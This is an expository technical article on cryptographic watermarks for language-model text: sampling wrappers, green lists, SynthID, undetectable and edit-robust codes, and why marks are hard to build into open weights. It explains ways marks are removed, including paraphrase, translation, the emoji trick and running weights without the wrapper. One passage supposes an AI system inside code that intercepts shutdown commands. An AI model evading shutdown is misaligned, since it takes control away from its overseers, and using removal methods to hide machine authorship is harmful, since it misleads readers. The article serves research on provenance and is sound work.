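# Cryptographic watermarking wrappers for AI models and the problem of building them into the weights

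## What a watermarking wrapper is and why it comes off

A cryptographic watermark is a statistical pattern in an AI model's output that only the holder of a secret key can detect. The key holder can use it to check later whether a passage of text came from a particular model. The pattern usually comes from a wrapper, which is code outside the neural network that changes how the system picks words without changing the network itself. Anyone who runs the network without that code gets unmarked text. Researchers have therefore tried to build in-weights watermarks, which the network's own parameters produce in everything it writes, but this is much harder.

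### From weights to words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Given the text so far, the network does arithmetic with those weights and returns one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

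$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The network computes only the logits. Separate, ordinary code called the sampler then draws one token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the example opening "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the only candidates for the next word are "overcast", "grey" and "sugary", with logits of 2, 2 and −4. At a temperature of 1, the first two each have a probability of just under 50 percent, and "sugary" has about 0.1 percent. A random number normally determines which word is chosen.

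The wrapper replaces that random number. It feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If "grey" gets 0.84 and "overcast" gets 0.31, the wrapper can choose "grey" because it has the higher number and the two words are equally likely. The numbers change with the preceding tokens, so "overcast" may be chosen elsewhere, and neither word is favored in the long run. When the probabilities are unequal, the wrapper uses a slightly more complex rule that gives each token the same overall chance that the network gave it.

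To test a text, the key's holder recomputes the numbers for its words and adds them up. This doesn't require the prompt or the network. In an unmarked text with 100 such even choices, the numbers average 0.5, so the total is near 50, give or take 3. In a marked text, each number is the larger of two, which averages two thirds, so the total is near 67. A cut-off of 56.7 would wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts (the false-positive rate) and correctly flag practically all marked ones (the true-positive rate). With only 10 choices and a cut-off that still flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, the true-positive rate drops to roughly 30 percent.

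Even a long text may have little room for a watermark, because many tokens involve no real choice. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a choice in which one of the two has a 99 percent chance has about 0.08 bits. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal started this family of methods, gave examples in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A model that lists the first 200 prime numbers has almost no freedom, except perhaps in the spacing. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent. A wrapper could leave a signal in such places only by making the text wrong.

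### Aaronson's proposal at OpenAI

Aaronson is a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. In 2022, OpenAI invited him to spend a year working on the foundations of AI safety, and he looked for a problem that theoretical computer science could help with. He was inspired partly by trolls who were impersonating people on his blog. Language models would make such impersonation easy, along with mass propaganda and ghostwritten term papers, and he noticed that most of the misuses he could think of depended on concealing the model's involvement.

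Aaronson set out the scheme in late 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and explained why he had not chosen something simpler. OpenAI could instead store every output and look up suspicious texts later, but answering such queries might reveal how other customers had used the model. A match would also be weak evidence that a text came from OpenAI's model if any competent system would produce the same text, such as a list of primes. He and Filan discussed another option, which was to train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. Classifiers at the time had flagged parts of the Bible as machine-written, and the task gets harder as models get better at writing like people.

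Aaronson liked that the wrapper "never goes inside the neural net". This made proofs possible, because one can prove theorems about the wrapper while treating the network as a black box that outputs probabilities. The proofs require knowing only how much entropy those probabilities contain on average, not how the network computed them. From that average, Aaronson could bound the number of tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence. He told Filan that research on what happens inside a trained network was, by contrast, almost entirely empirical.

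Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared customers would switch to a competitor that didn't watermark its output. Google and Anthropic have since adopted closely related schemes.

Aaronson acknowledged from the start that some changes to the text remove the watermark. Deleting a few words or shuffling some sentences leaves most of the short word sequences intact, and the signal with them. Having a second model paraphrase the text destroys the signal, and so does asking for the text in French and then machine-translating it. Those methods remove the mark after the wrapper has added it, and they take some trouble. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, a user can skip the marking altogether.

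### The same weights on two machines

Suppose a company runs a model and a watermarking wrapper on its own server. A user sends the prompt about the weather. The network returns its logits, the wrapper applies the key, and the server picks "grey". It would pick "grey" after those exact words every time, because the key and the preceding tokens determine the numbers the wrapper uses. The company's detector later adds up the scores over a long answer and gets a total near 67, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

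Now the company publishes the weights, and the user downloads them and runs the same prompt at home. The network returns the same logits, but an ordinary sampler draws the word using the computer's own random numbers, so "grey" comes up about half the time regardless of the key. The text is just as good as the server's, but over 100 such choices the detector's total falls back to about 50, the total expected for text with no watermark.

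Removing the wrapper hardly counts as an attack, because the user does not need to learn the key or even know that a watermark exists. Keeping the key secret does not prevent removal, because the key does not affect the weights.

Shipping the wrapper's code with the weights does not help much, because the user can leave it switched off. According to the developer page for Google's *SynthID*, a watermarking system whose text version is open source, the watermark needs no additional training. A developer turns it on by passing a configuration to the function that generates text, and without that configuration the same model writes text without a watermark. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the watermark that comes with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which marks the output of every request that does not opt out once an operator has turned it on. Both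 watermarks are settings in the software around the model.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between a provider who controls the choice of tokens and a user who has the weights and can pick any sampler. *MarkTune* (Zhao and Wu, 2025) says that wrapper watermarks are "not applicable" to open-weight models. That seems right if the aim is to mark text from users who don't want it marked. A wrapper still works for users who choose to run one to label their output.

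Filan has made a broader version of the objection, in which the user needs only the model's probabilities, not its weights. The user can request the distribution over the next token, draw a token from it themselves, append the result and repeat. Filan suspected that the activations of the last layer, the internal numbers from which the network computes its logits, might also work if a user had enough of them. A company that wants its watermark to hold must therefore restrict who can see these values, and some useful safety research depends on seeing them. Filan thought the watermark's benefit too small to justify hindering that research. He argued that most of the time a reader wants to know whether the supposed author endorses a text, and a digital signature can settle that.

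The argument about signatures is weaker than the one about internals, because Aaronson is concerned with cases where someone hides the model's role, and a student who hands in a machine-written essay will be willing to sign it. The argument about internals is correct for wrappers, and it means that watermarking gives companies a reason to keep their models' internals secret. Filan noted that if the mark could be built into the weights, a company could share the internals without giving up the mark. Someone had pointed him to a paper that claimed to do this. He could not work out how the method worked, but said it would ease his concern if it did.

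### What it would mean to stamp a model

Aaronson had reached the same problem while discussing a cryptographic off switch with Filan. The switch would be a hidden response in the network that shut an AI system down when it received a secret input. Filan suggested using the watermark as the trigger, so that the system would shut down whenever it processed text with a high enough watermark score. Aaronson answered that somebody would then have to hide the scoring function inside the network, and that he did not even know how to change the weights so that the output naturally carries the mark, which is a more basic step. He described the open question as "how do you take that wrapper and put it inside the model?"

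In *Neurocryptography*, Aaronson (2023) used the title word to mean putting cryptographic functions "inside or on top of AI models". The wrapper is the version on top. Two years later, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, he posed the general question of in what senses, if any, one can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own. From this he drew the research question of whether a watermark could be placed in the underlying ideas, where it would survive translation and paraphrase.

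A wrapper controls the random numbers used to choose each token, so it can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Once an open-weight model is released, the user's sampler supplies those numbers, and the publisher can only put a signal in the probabilities. For any given key, a watermark in the weights therefore has to make some tokens more likely than they were in the original model. If the favoured tokens also need to change with the preceding words, as they do under a wrapper, the weights have to imitate the keyed function too.

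"Recognisable" is also ambiguous, since a mark may identify a piece of output, a copy of a model, or a behaviour under a secret input. A mark on output shows where a passage came from, and the examiner needs the passage and the key but no access to any model. A developer who suspects that a competitor's product is a relabelled copy of its own network needs evidence about the network itself, and may look for it in the parameters without reading any output. A secret-trigger mark is an unusual response that the developer has planted for an input nobody else knows, and it appears only when someone supplies that input.

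These overlap in practice, because a developer can use a secret trigger to identify a copy, but they are poor substitutes for one another. A secret trigger might prove that a rival's chatbot runs on stolen weights without showing whether that chatbot wrote a particular newspaper article. *SAME* (2026), a paper on marking open models, sorts earlier methods along similar lines and notes a different weakness in each group: marks made during sampling depend on the sampler, modifying the model can weaken evidence in the parameters, and further training can overwrite a planted response.

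### Four measures

Any proposal for a watermark has to do reasonably well on detection, output quality, secrecy and durability.

Detection means the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate. Neither rate is worth much alone, since a detector that flags every text has a perfect true-positive rate. Even a 1 percent false-positive rate is a problem in some settings. A university that checks 10,000 honestly written essays would wrongly accuse 100 students. Results also depend on the length and entropy of the test passages, so a figure for 200-token news stories is a poor guide to results on short answers or computer code.

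Researchers judge output quality by human ratings, scores on standard tasks and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text (lower is usually better). Making an in-weights watermark easier to detect tends to reduce output quality. When Xue and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a common watermark and doubled the watermark's strength, the text became much easier to detect and its perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0.

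The first thing to keep secret is the watermarking key. Publishing it would usefully let anyone check a text for the mark, but Filan and Aaronson discussed how people could abuse it. A cheat could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. A competitor could write something vile, add OpenAI's watermark and blame OpenAI. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which a public key checks for the mark and only a private key can insert it, but in 2023 he did not know how to build one. Secrecy is even harder with open weights, because the user can inspect every parameter for traces of the mark.

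Durability is how much of an in-weights watermark survives later changes to the model. Users fine-tune models by training them further on new data, merge them with other models by combining the weights, or shrink them by storing the weights at lower precision. A secret mark is not necessarily durable. Aaronson gives the example of an off switch that nobody can find in the weights. An AI system could still run inside code that intercepts any shutdown command and replaces it with something else. Ordinary fine-tuning also damages marks, even when nobody intends to remove them. The mark that Xue and colleagues designed to withstand such changes had a true-positive rate of 0.70 after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 0.37 after 1,500, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

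## Proofs about watermarks applied during sampling

In the weather example, the wrapper could choose between two equally likely words by taking the one with the higher pseudorandom number. This rule fails when the probabilities differ. With three candidates, each has the highest number a third of the time regardless of its probability, so the model would write "The weather today was cold and sugary" in a third of cases.

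### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson gave the general rule in his interview with AXRP (2023). The network gives candidate token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the pseudorandom function turns the key, the preceding tokens and that candidate into a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The wrapper picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

An unlikely token has a large exponent, which shrinks its value unless $r_i$ is very close to 1. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.9 and an $r_i$ of 0.60, so its value is about 0.57. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.1 and an $r_i$ of 0.97, its value is $0.97^{10}$, or about 0.74, and the sampler picks it. With an $r_i$ of 0.90, its value would be only 0.35, and the sampler would pick "grey" instead.

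Such upsets happen exactly as often as they should. Suppose token $i$ gets the number $r$. It beats another token $j$ when $r_j < r^{p_j/p_i}$, and since $r_j$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is $r^{p_j/p_i}$. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to $1-p_i$. Multiplying their chances together and averaging over $r$ gives

$$\Pr[i\text{ wins}]=\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i} r^{p_j/p_i}\,dr=\int_0^1 r^{(1-p_i)/p_i}\,dr=p_i .$$

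Goldwasser's *Watermarking Large Language Models* proves the same result using a race between clocks, in which the clocks of more likely tokens tend to ring sooner. Statisticians already knew this way of sampling as the Gumbel-max trick, so the method is often called the Gumbel scheme.

The detector recomputes the number $r$ for each token, but now it adds up $-\ln(1-r)$. For unmarked text, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so 100 tokens score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

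In marked text the winning numbers crowd towards 1. The integral above shows by how much. When a token of probability $p$ wins, its number behaves like the highest of $1/p$ random draws, and its term in the score averages

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+p .$$

For a token with probability 1/4 this is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14$, or about 2.08. When $1/p$ isn't a whole number, the digamma function interpolates between the whole-number values. The table applies this to 100 tokens with the same kind of choice at every step. A cut-off of about 125 wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts.

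| Choice at each step | Entropy per token | Average score, 100 tokens | Marked texts flagged | Tokens needed to flag 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 bits | 100 | 1 percent | No number is enough |
| Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 126 | About half | About 400 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1 bit | 150 | About 99 percent | About 100 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 2 bits | 208 | Practically all | About 25 |

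Detection therefore depends steeply on entropy. By Aaronson's theorem, the number of tokens needed is proportional to $\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$, where $\delta$ is the average entropy per token and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy roughly quadruples the length, as the last column shows. Lowering the chance of error adds comparatively little length, because $\alpha$ enters only through a logarithm.

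The logarithmic score isn't always best. For choices between two equally likely options, adding up the plain numbers, as in the weather example, separates marked from unmarked text slightly better. Goldwasser notes that later work in the *Annals of Statistics* found the standard detection rules relatively weak in some cases and derived better ones.

A developer also has to choose how many tokens go into each calculation. Aaronson and Kirchner used runs of five, including the candidate token. If an editor changes one word in every $K$, the runs should be shorter than $K$, or few will survive intact. But short runs recur more often, and whenever the same preceding tokens recur, the scheme reuses the same numbers. This repetition is the main weakness of the scheme's guarantee.

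### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known alternative, which changes the probabilities themselves. The wrapper hashes the previous token, scrambling it into a number that seeds a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list. If the hash uses a secret key, only the key holder can rebuild the lists.

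The simplest version never picks a red token. That makes detection easy, since an ordinary writer would use red tokens about half the time if the lists were equal in size, but it damages the text. "Obama" might land on the red list after "Barack". So Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead add a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and then sample as usual. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with Aaronson's.)

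With $\delta=2$, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red, and the two start out equally likely, their probabilities become 88 and 12 percent. A red token with a probability of 99.9 percent falls to no less than 99.3 percent. The wrapper therefore has much less effect when one token is already almost certain than when several are about equally likely.

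The detector counts the green tokens $|s|_G$ among the $T$ tokens of a text and calculates how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 36-token passage would contain 9 green tokens on average by chance. The passage contained 28, which would happen by chance with a probability of about $6\times10^{-14}$.

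Kirchenbauer and colleagues also generated about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and $\delta=2$. Marked passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average. With a threshold of $z=4$, or about 128 green tokens, the detector has a theoretical false-positive rate of 0.003 percent, and it caught 98.4 percent of the marked passages. Those it missed were mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model was reciting memorised text. When they dropped the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all the others.

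That false-positive rate depends on every token being a separate trial. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" thirty times scores thirty green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

The green-list method distorts the distribution even when averaged over all possible keys. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, with half the vocabulary green and $\delta=2$. If both words have the same color, nothing changes. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 0.985, and if only the other word is green, it falls to 0.549. The average over the four equally likely colorings is 0.83, not 0.9. The loss when the likelier word is red outweighs the gain when it is green, so the model picks its second choice more often than it would without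 the watermark.

A green list shifts the odds but leaves each choice of token partly random, whereas under Aaronson's rule a given key and context always produce the same token. It is probably easier to train a network to imitate a moderate shift in the odds than a fixed choice.

### The SynthID tournament

Google published its text-watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in October 2024, as Axios reported in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Aaronson calls the version in Gemini "extremely similar" to his own proposal. Both aim to use a key to choose tokens without changing their average probabilities, but SynthID-Text chooses them through a knockout tournament.

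The key and the preceding tokens determine a string of pseudorandom bits for every token in the vocabulary, with one bit for each round. The sampler draws candidates from the network's distribution, allowing duplicates, and pairs them off. Three rounds require eight candidates, perhaps five copies of "grey" and three of "overcast". In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The sampler then pairs the winners and compares their second bits, and so on until one token remains.

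Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entrants for each token of text. Fortunately one can calculate the effect of a round without holding it. If $g_i$ is the token's bit in that round, and $G$ is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1, the token's new probability is

$$p_i' = p_i\,(1+g_i-G).$$

To someone without the key, each bit looks like a fair coin toss, so $g_i$ and $G$ both average one half. These averages cancel, so $p_i'$ averages $p_i$. The same holds after every later round, since each uses fresh bits. The average is preserved only when each match has two candidates. With three, a word with probability 0.9 would fall to about 0.88 on average after one round.

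The detector averages the bits of the text's tokens over all rounds. Unmarked text gives 0.5. A single round on an even choice between two tokens raises the average to 0.625. The gain from one round is $(1-\sum_i p_i^2)/4$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, so it is zero when one token is certain. Later rounds add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of tokens.

### Distortion-free and undetectable

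Both Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament are distortion-free, which means that averaging over random keys leaves the distribution of a single output unchanged. But a company doesn't draw a new key for every answer. If a user opens twenty new conversations and asks each time for heads or tails, Aaronson's rule gives the same answer every time, because the same context and key produce the same random numbers. An unmarked model that was equally likely to give either answer would produce twenty matching answers only about once in 524,000 attempts, so the user can detect the watermark without knowing anything about the key.

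Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, identify this gap in Aaronson's guarantee, which holds only if no two outputs share a run of tokens of a certain length. A scheme by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues has a similar problem. It stores one long list of random numbers and uses the first number for the first token of every response, the second for the second token, and so on. Any single response looks normal, but the opening words of all responses are biased in the same way. The company could rotate among many lists, but the detector would then have to compare a suspicious text with each of them.

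*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests for both green lists and fixed random numbers that prompt a model for low-entropy output. It can be read as a practical counterpart to these definitions.

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) concede that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since some changes to a model are harmless. They argue for undetectability anyway because nobody can measure quality across everything people do with a model. In an everyday version of the heads-or-tails example, a user who asks for a story idea twenty times and gets the same one every time has a worse product.

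Christ, Gunn and Zamir define undetectability as a game. An efficient algorithm $D$ can send any prompts it likes, choosing each in light of earlier answers, to the original model and to a second system. The second system is either the original model again or the watermarked one, $\mathsf{Wat}$, with a secret key $sk$. The watermark is undetectable if every such algorithm satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[D^{\mathsf{Model},\mathsf{Model}}=1]-\Pr[D^{\mathsf{Model},\mathsf{Wat}_{sk}}=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

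Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and "negl" is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$. If an efficient quality test gave the watermarked model lower scores, it could be used to win the game, so an undetectable watermark can't lower the scores on any such test.

### An undetectable construction

Christ and colleagues begin with a simple scheme. The wrapper generates complete responses and hashes each one with the key until a hash starts with $b$ zeros, then returns that response. The detector hashes a text with the same key and checks for the zeros. With $b=10$, the wrapper needs about 1,000 attempts per response and the detector wrongly flags about one text in 1,000. As long as the wrapper almost never hashes the same response twice, each attempt has the same independent chance of being accepted, so the selection doesn't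 favor any particular kind of response.

Entropy matters because of the condition about repeats. Christ and colleagues measure the empirical entropy of a response, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model would produce it. A response that took 40 choices, each between two equally likely options, has 40 bits. The wrapper does not watermark low-entropy responses, and Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable scheme can, because these responses come up often enough for an observer to notice a change in their frequency.

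Their main scheme avoids the thousand attempts by marking one token at a time. The wrapper first samples normally and tracks the empirical entropy. Once the opening has enough entropy, the wrapper feeds it and the key into the pseudorandom function and uses the outputs to choose the remaining tokens. Two responses share these outputs only if they share the whole opening, which the entropy requirement makes very unlikely. Christ and colleagues show a sample essay on music and mathematics whose opening has 40 bits of entropy. At that setting, a user would have to repeat a prompt about a million times before two openings were likely to match.

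A second version divides the text into blocks so that the detector can work on an excerpt. Each block has enough entropy to supply the numbers for the next. The detector doesn't know where the blocks begin, so it tries the possible positions until it finds two neighbouring blocks where the second fits the numbers supplied by the first.

The scheme is also sound, meaning that any text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of being falsely flagged. These guarantees rest only on the standard assumption that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from them.

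The guarantee of detection is much weaker in practice than the other two. A text of length $L$ needs empirical entropy on the order of $\lambda\sqrt{L}$, because the signal has to exceed random fluctuations in the score, which grow with $\sqrt{L}$. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the requirement for the excerpt version as $\frac{8}{\ln 2}\lambda\sqrt{L}$. With a 128-bit security parameter and length counted in bits, the theorem only covers texts of at least about 2.2 million bits, even if every bit is a fair coin toss. That is about 128,000 tokens at GPT-4's 17 bits per token. A detector that accepted a 1 percent error rate would need far less text, but it would lose the theorem's near-certainty. As of 2024, according to *Black-Box Detection*, the scheme lacked experimental validation and seemed hard to make practical, mainly because it generated text slowly.

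### Codes that tolerate edits

The schemes of Aaronson, of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and of Christ, Gunn and Zamir all need stretches of text to survive unchanged. The emoji attack exploits this. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, so the detector receives different runs of tokens from the ones the wrapper used.

Christ and Gunn address this with a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a reader can recover the message from a damaged copy. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the decoding key can detect that structure, and the codewords look like random bits to everyone else.

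The wrapper creates a fresh codeword for each response and treats the text as a string of bits. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the wrapper copies the codeword's bit. When the model gives 1 a probability of only 0.1, the wrapper writes 0 if the codeword's bit is 0, and if the codeword's bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 0.2. A 1 still appears 10 percent of the time, but the bit matches the codeword 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The finished text is a noisy copy of the codeword, and later edits add more noise.

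The decoding key is a list of small groups of positions. In a clean codeword, each group contains an even number of 1s (leaving aside a fixed mask that the detector can undo). Suppose the key lists 1,000 groups of five positions. In unrelated text, about 500 groups will be even, give or take 16. If 10 percent of the codeword's bits have flipped, about 664 will be even, and at 20 percent, about 539. At 40 percent, the noise level in the low-entropy example, about 500 will be even, the same as in unrelated text. The proof covers any fixed share of flipped bits below one half, provided the codeword is long enough.

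The group size is a compromise. Noise ruins large groups quickly, while an attacker can find small ones by trial and error because 1,000 positions contain only about 166 million groups of three. Christ and Gunn let the group size grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

Christ and Gunn's proof needs stronger assumptions than one-way functions, mainly Learning Parity with Noise. This assumption concerns a secret string of bits and many random sets of positions in it. For each set, an algorithm is told whether the secret has an odd number of 1s there, but the answer is wrong a fixed share of the time. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these answers from coin tosses. Christ and Gunn either assume that this holds even against attackers with time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, or combine the ordinary version with a less familiar assumption called planted XOR, which says that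 nobody can efficiently detect a small group of bit strings that XOR to zero when it is hidden in otherwise random data.

An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a known result made the planted XOR assumption false for the parameters in an earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper. They changed the parameters without losing any of their theorems, and also fixed a separate mistake in the robustness proof. The episode is a reason to trust such assumptions less than the ones behind everyday encryption.

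Deleted words are harder to handle than changed ones because each deletion shifts the position of every later word. Christ and Gunn replace each bit of the codeword with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. A few deletions move the boundaries of the blocks, but most majorities still match the codeword's bits. The resulting watermark can survive any fixed rate of random deletions below 100 percent, provided the text has high entropy and doesn't repeat words too often.

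*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) drops the assumption that deletions are random, which real editing doesn't satisfy. It tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions by using codes with more symbols than 0 and 1. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) extends edit tolerance to low-entropy text, but for arbitrary edits the tolerated fraction is very small and the proof depends on a newer "permuted codes conjecture". *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) builds an undetectable scheme on the assumption that noisy parity functions are hard to learn.

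### Signatures that anyone can check

Every detector described so far needs the secret key. Aaronson wanted a mark that anyone could check but only the company could insert. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues built one in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) by hiding a digital signature in the text. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

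The model first writes an opening passage normally. The wrapper hashes the passage, signs the hash, adds error correction to the signature, and scrambles the result so that the bits look random. Then it writes the rest of the text in short blocks, one for each bit. It samples each block until its hash equals the next bit, which takes two attempts on average. To check a text, a reader hashes the blocks to recover the bits, undoes the scrambling and error correction, and verifies the signature against the opening.

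Fairoze and colleagues assume that any sufficiently long run of consecutive tokens contains enough entropy. Without the public key, no efficient algorithm can tell the watermarked output from the model's ordinary text. They implemented the scheme and report that their formal claims held in practice.

This kind of watermark needs long text and is fragile. If a signature with error correction takes 400 bits and each bit takes ten tokens, the text needs 4,000 tokens after the opening. Error correction can repair some damage to the later blocks, but changing a single word of the opening changes its hash, and that copy of the signature no longer verifies. Christ and Gunn avoid choosing between openness and robustness by using two detectors. The public can run an unforgeable check on text that is close to intact, while the company keeps a secret detector that tolerates more editing.

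### Who controls the sampler

All of these results depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. If one-way functions do not exist, much of modern cryptography would break too, which would matter far more than the loss of watermarks.

For open-weight models, the most important assumption is that the key holder controls the sampler. In the construction of Christ and colleagues, the watermarking algorithm receives the network's probabilities and picks the next token itself. According to lecture notes from MIT, watermarking "requires cooperation from model owners", and once the weights are public, it requires the cooperation of everyone who runs the model.

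The theorems guarantee detection only for text generated with the watermarking algorithm. If a user downloads the weights and generates text with an ordinary sampler, that text is independent of the key. Soundness, the same guarantee that protects an honest student from a false accusation, then implies that the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging the text.

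## Proofs about hiding a cryptographic function inside a network

Once the weights are public, the user supplies the random numbers, so a publisher can leave a signal only in the network's probabilities. Having the network generate its own random numbers would not help. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that any randomness a model uses comes either from the machine it runs on or from its weights and input. The user controls the machine and can recompute anything derived from the weights and input.

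### How much the probabilities have to change

Let $P$ be the distribution of texts that the unmarked model writes in response to some prompt, and $Q$ the distribution for the marked model. A detector flags some set $A$ of texts. Its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$, and its false-positive rate on the unmarked model's text is $P(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$d_{TV}(Q,P)=\frac12\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|=\max_A\,\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr).$$

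The right-hand side is the largest gap that any set of texts can produce, so for every detector

$$\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}\le d_{TV}(Q,P).$$

This holds even if the detector has the key and unlimited computing power. If a watermark shifts a 50–50 choice between two words to 60–40, the distance for that token is 0.10, and a detector given only that token can flag marked text at most 10 percentage points more often than unmarked text.

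A detector with a true-positive rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent needs a distance of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. This distance is measured over whole texts, where small changes to individual tokens add up, so the marked model doesn't have to write very different text.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how they add up. It is the average of $\ln\bigl(Q(x)/P(x)\bigr)$ over the marked model's texts, and the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences of its tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use to limit how well anyone can spot a tampered network, connects it to the total variation distance:

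$$d_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{KL}\ge 2\times 0.94^2\approx 1.77\text{ nats}.$$

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Over 300 tokens, 1.77 nats is about 0.006 nats per token, which is equivalent to shifting an even choice between two words to roughly 55 and 45 percent.

The real requirement is higher than the minimum Pinsker's inequality gives. In a text of 300 such 55–45 choices, the best possible detector would count the favored words, and at a 1 percent false-positive rate it would catch a little over a quarter of marked texts. For the detector to catch 95 percent, the watermark would have to move each choice to about 61–39, or roughly 0.025 nats per token. The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues makes a much larger change. At its usual strength, it moves an even choice between a green and a red word to 88–12, or 0.33 nats.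 Some change is unavoidable, but it can be small in a long text with enough real choices, and it must be larger in a text with fewer.

The bound does not cover false alarms on human writing. People write differently from a model, so a detector might tell their writing apart without any watermark, as the classifiers that Aaronson rejected try to do.

### Why an exact copy of Aaronson's rule would fail

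Because Aaronson's rule always picks the same token for a given key and context, a network that copied it exactly would have to give that token a probability of almost 1 at every step. The user's random numbers would then have almost no effect, and the same prompt would get nearly the same answer every time. For an even choice between two words, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, more than 100 times the minimum above.

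A network could in principle avoid the repetition by imitating the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, in which the key and a normally sampled opening determine the later choices. The user's sampler would produce a different opening, and so a different text, each time. But the user can also see the network's probabilities, and after the opening nearly all of them would be close to 0 or 1, which would be very odd for a language model writing a story.

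Moderate shifts in the odds, like those of a green list, avoid this problem. But the network still has to compute a keyed function to keep outsiders from working out the pattern.

### Training cannot install a strong keyed function

A network may be able to memorise the function for a simple green list. If the list depends only on the previous token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 lists to learn. Aaronson and Kirchner's prototype used the four preceding tokens, which gives about $6\times10^{18}$ possible contexts. That is too many for any network to memorise, so the network would have to learn the function itself.

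Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, on joint work with David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer and Eyal Ronen, describes repeated attempts to train networks on the inputs and outputs of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. All the attempts failed, because a good cipher leaves no simple pattern to learn. The networks could memorise the training examples but could not encrypt anything new.

Kaneko proves a general version of this for functions that recognise a secret trigger. Suppose an attacker installs such a function purely by training a network on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a network that computes nearly the same function. The training is therefore an algorithm for learning the function from examples, so it must fail if no efficient algorithm can learn the function. The proof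 assumes that the secret reaches the network only through the labels.

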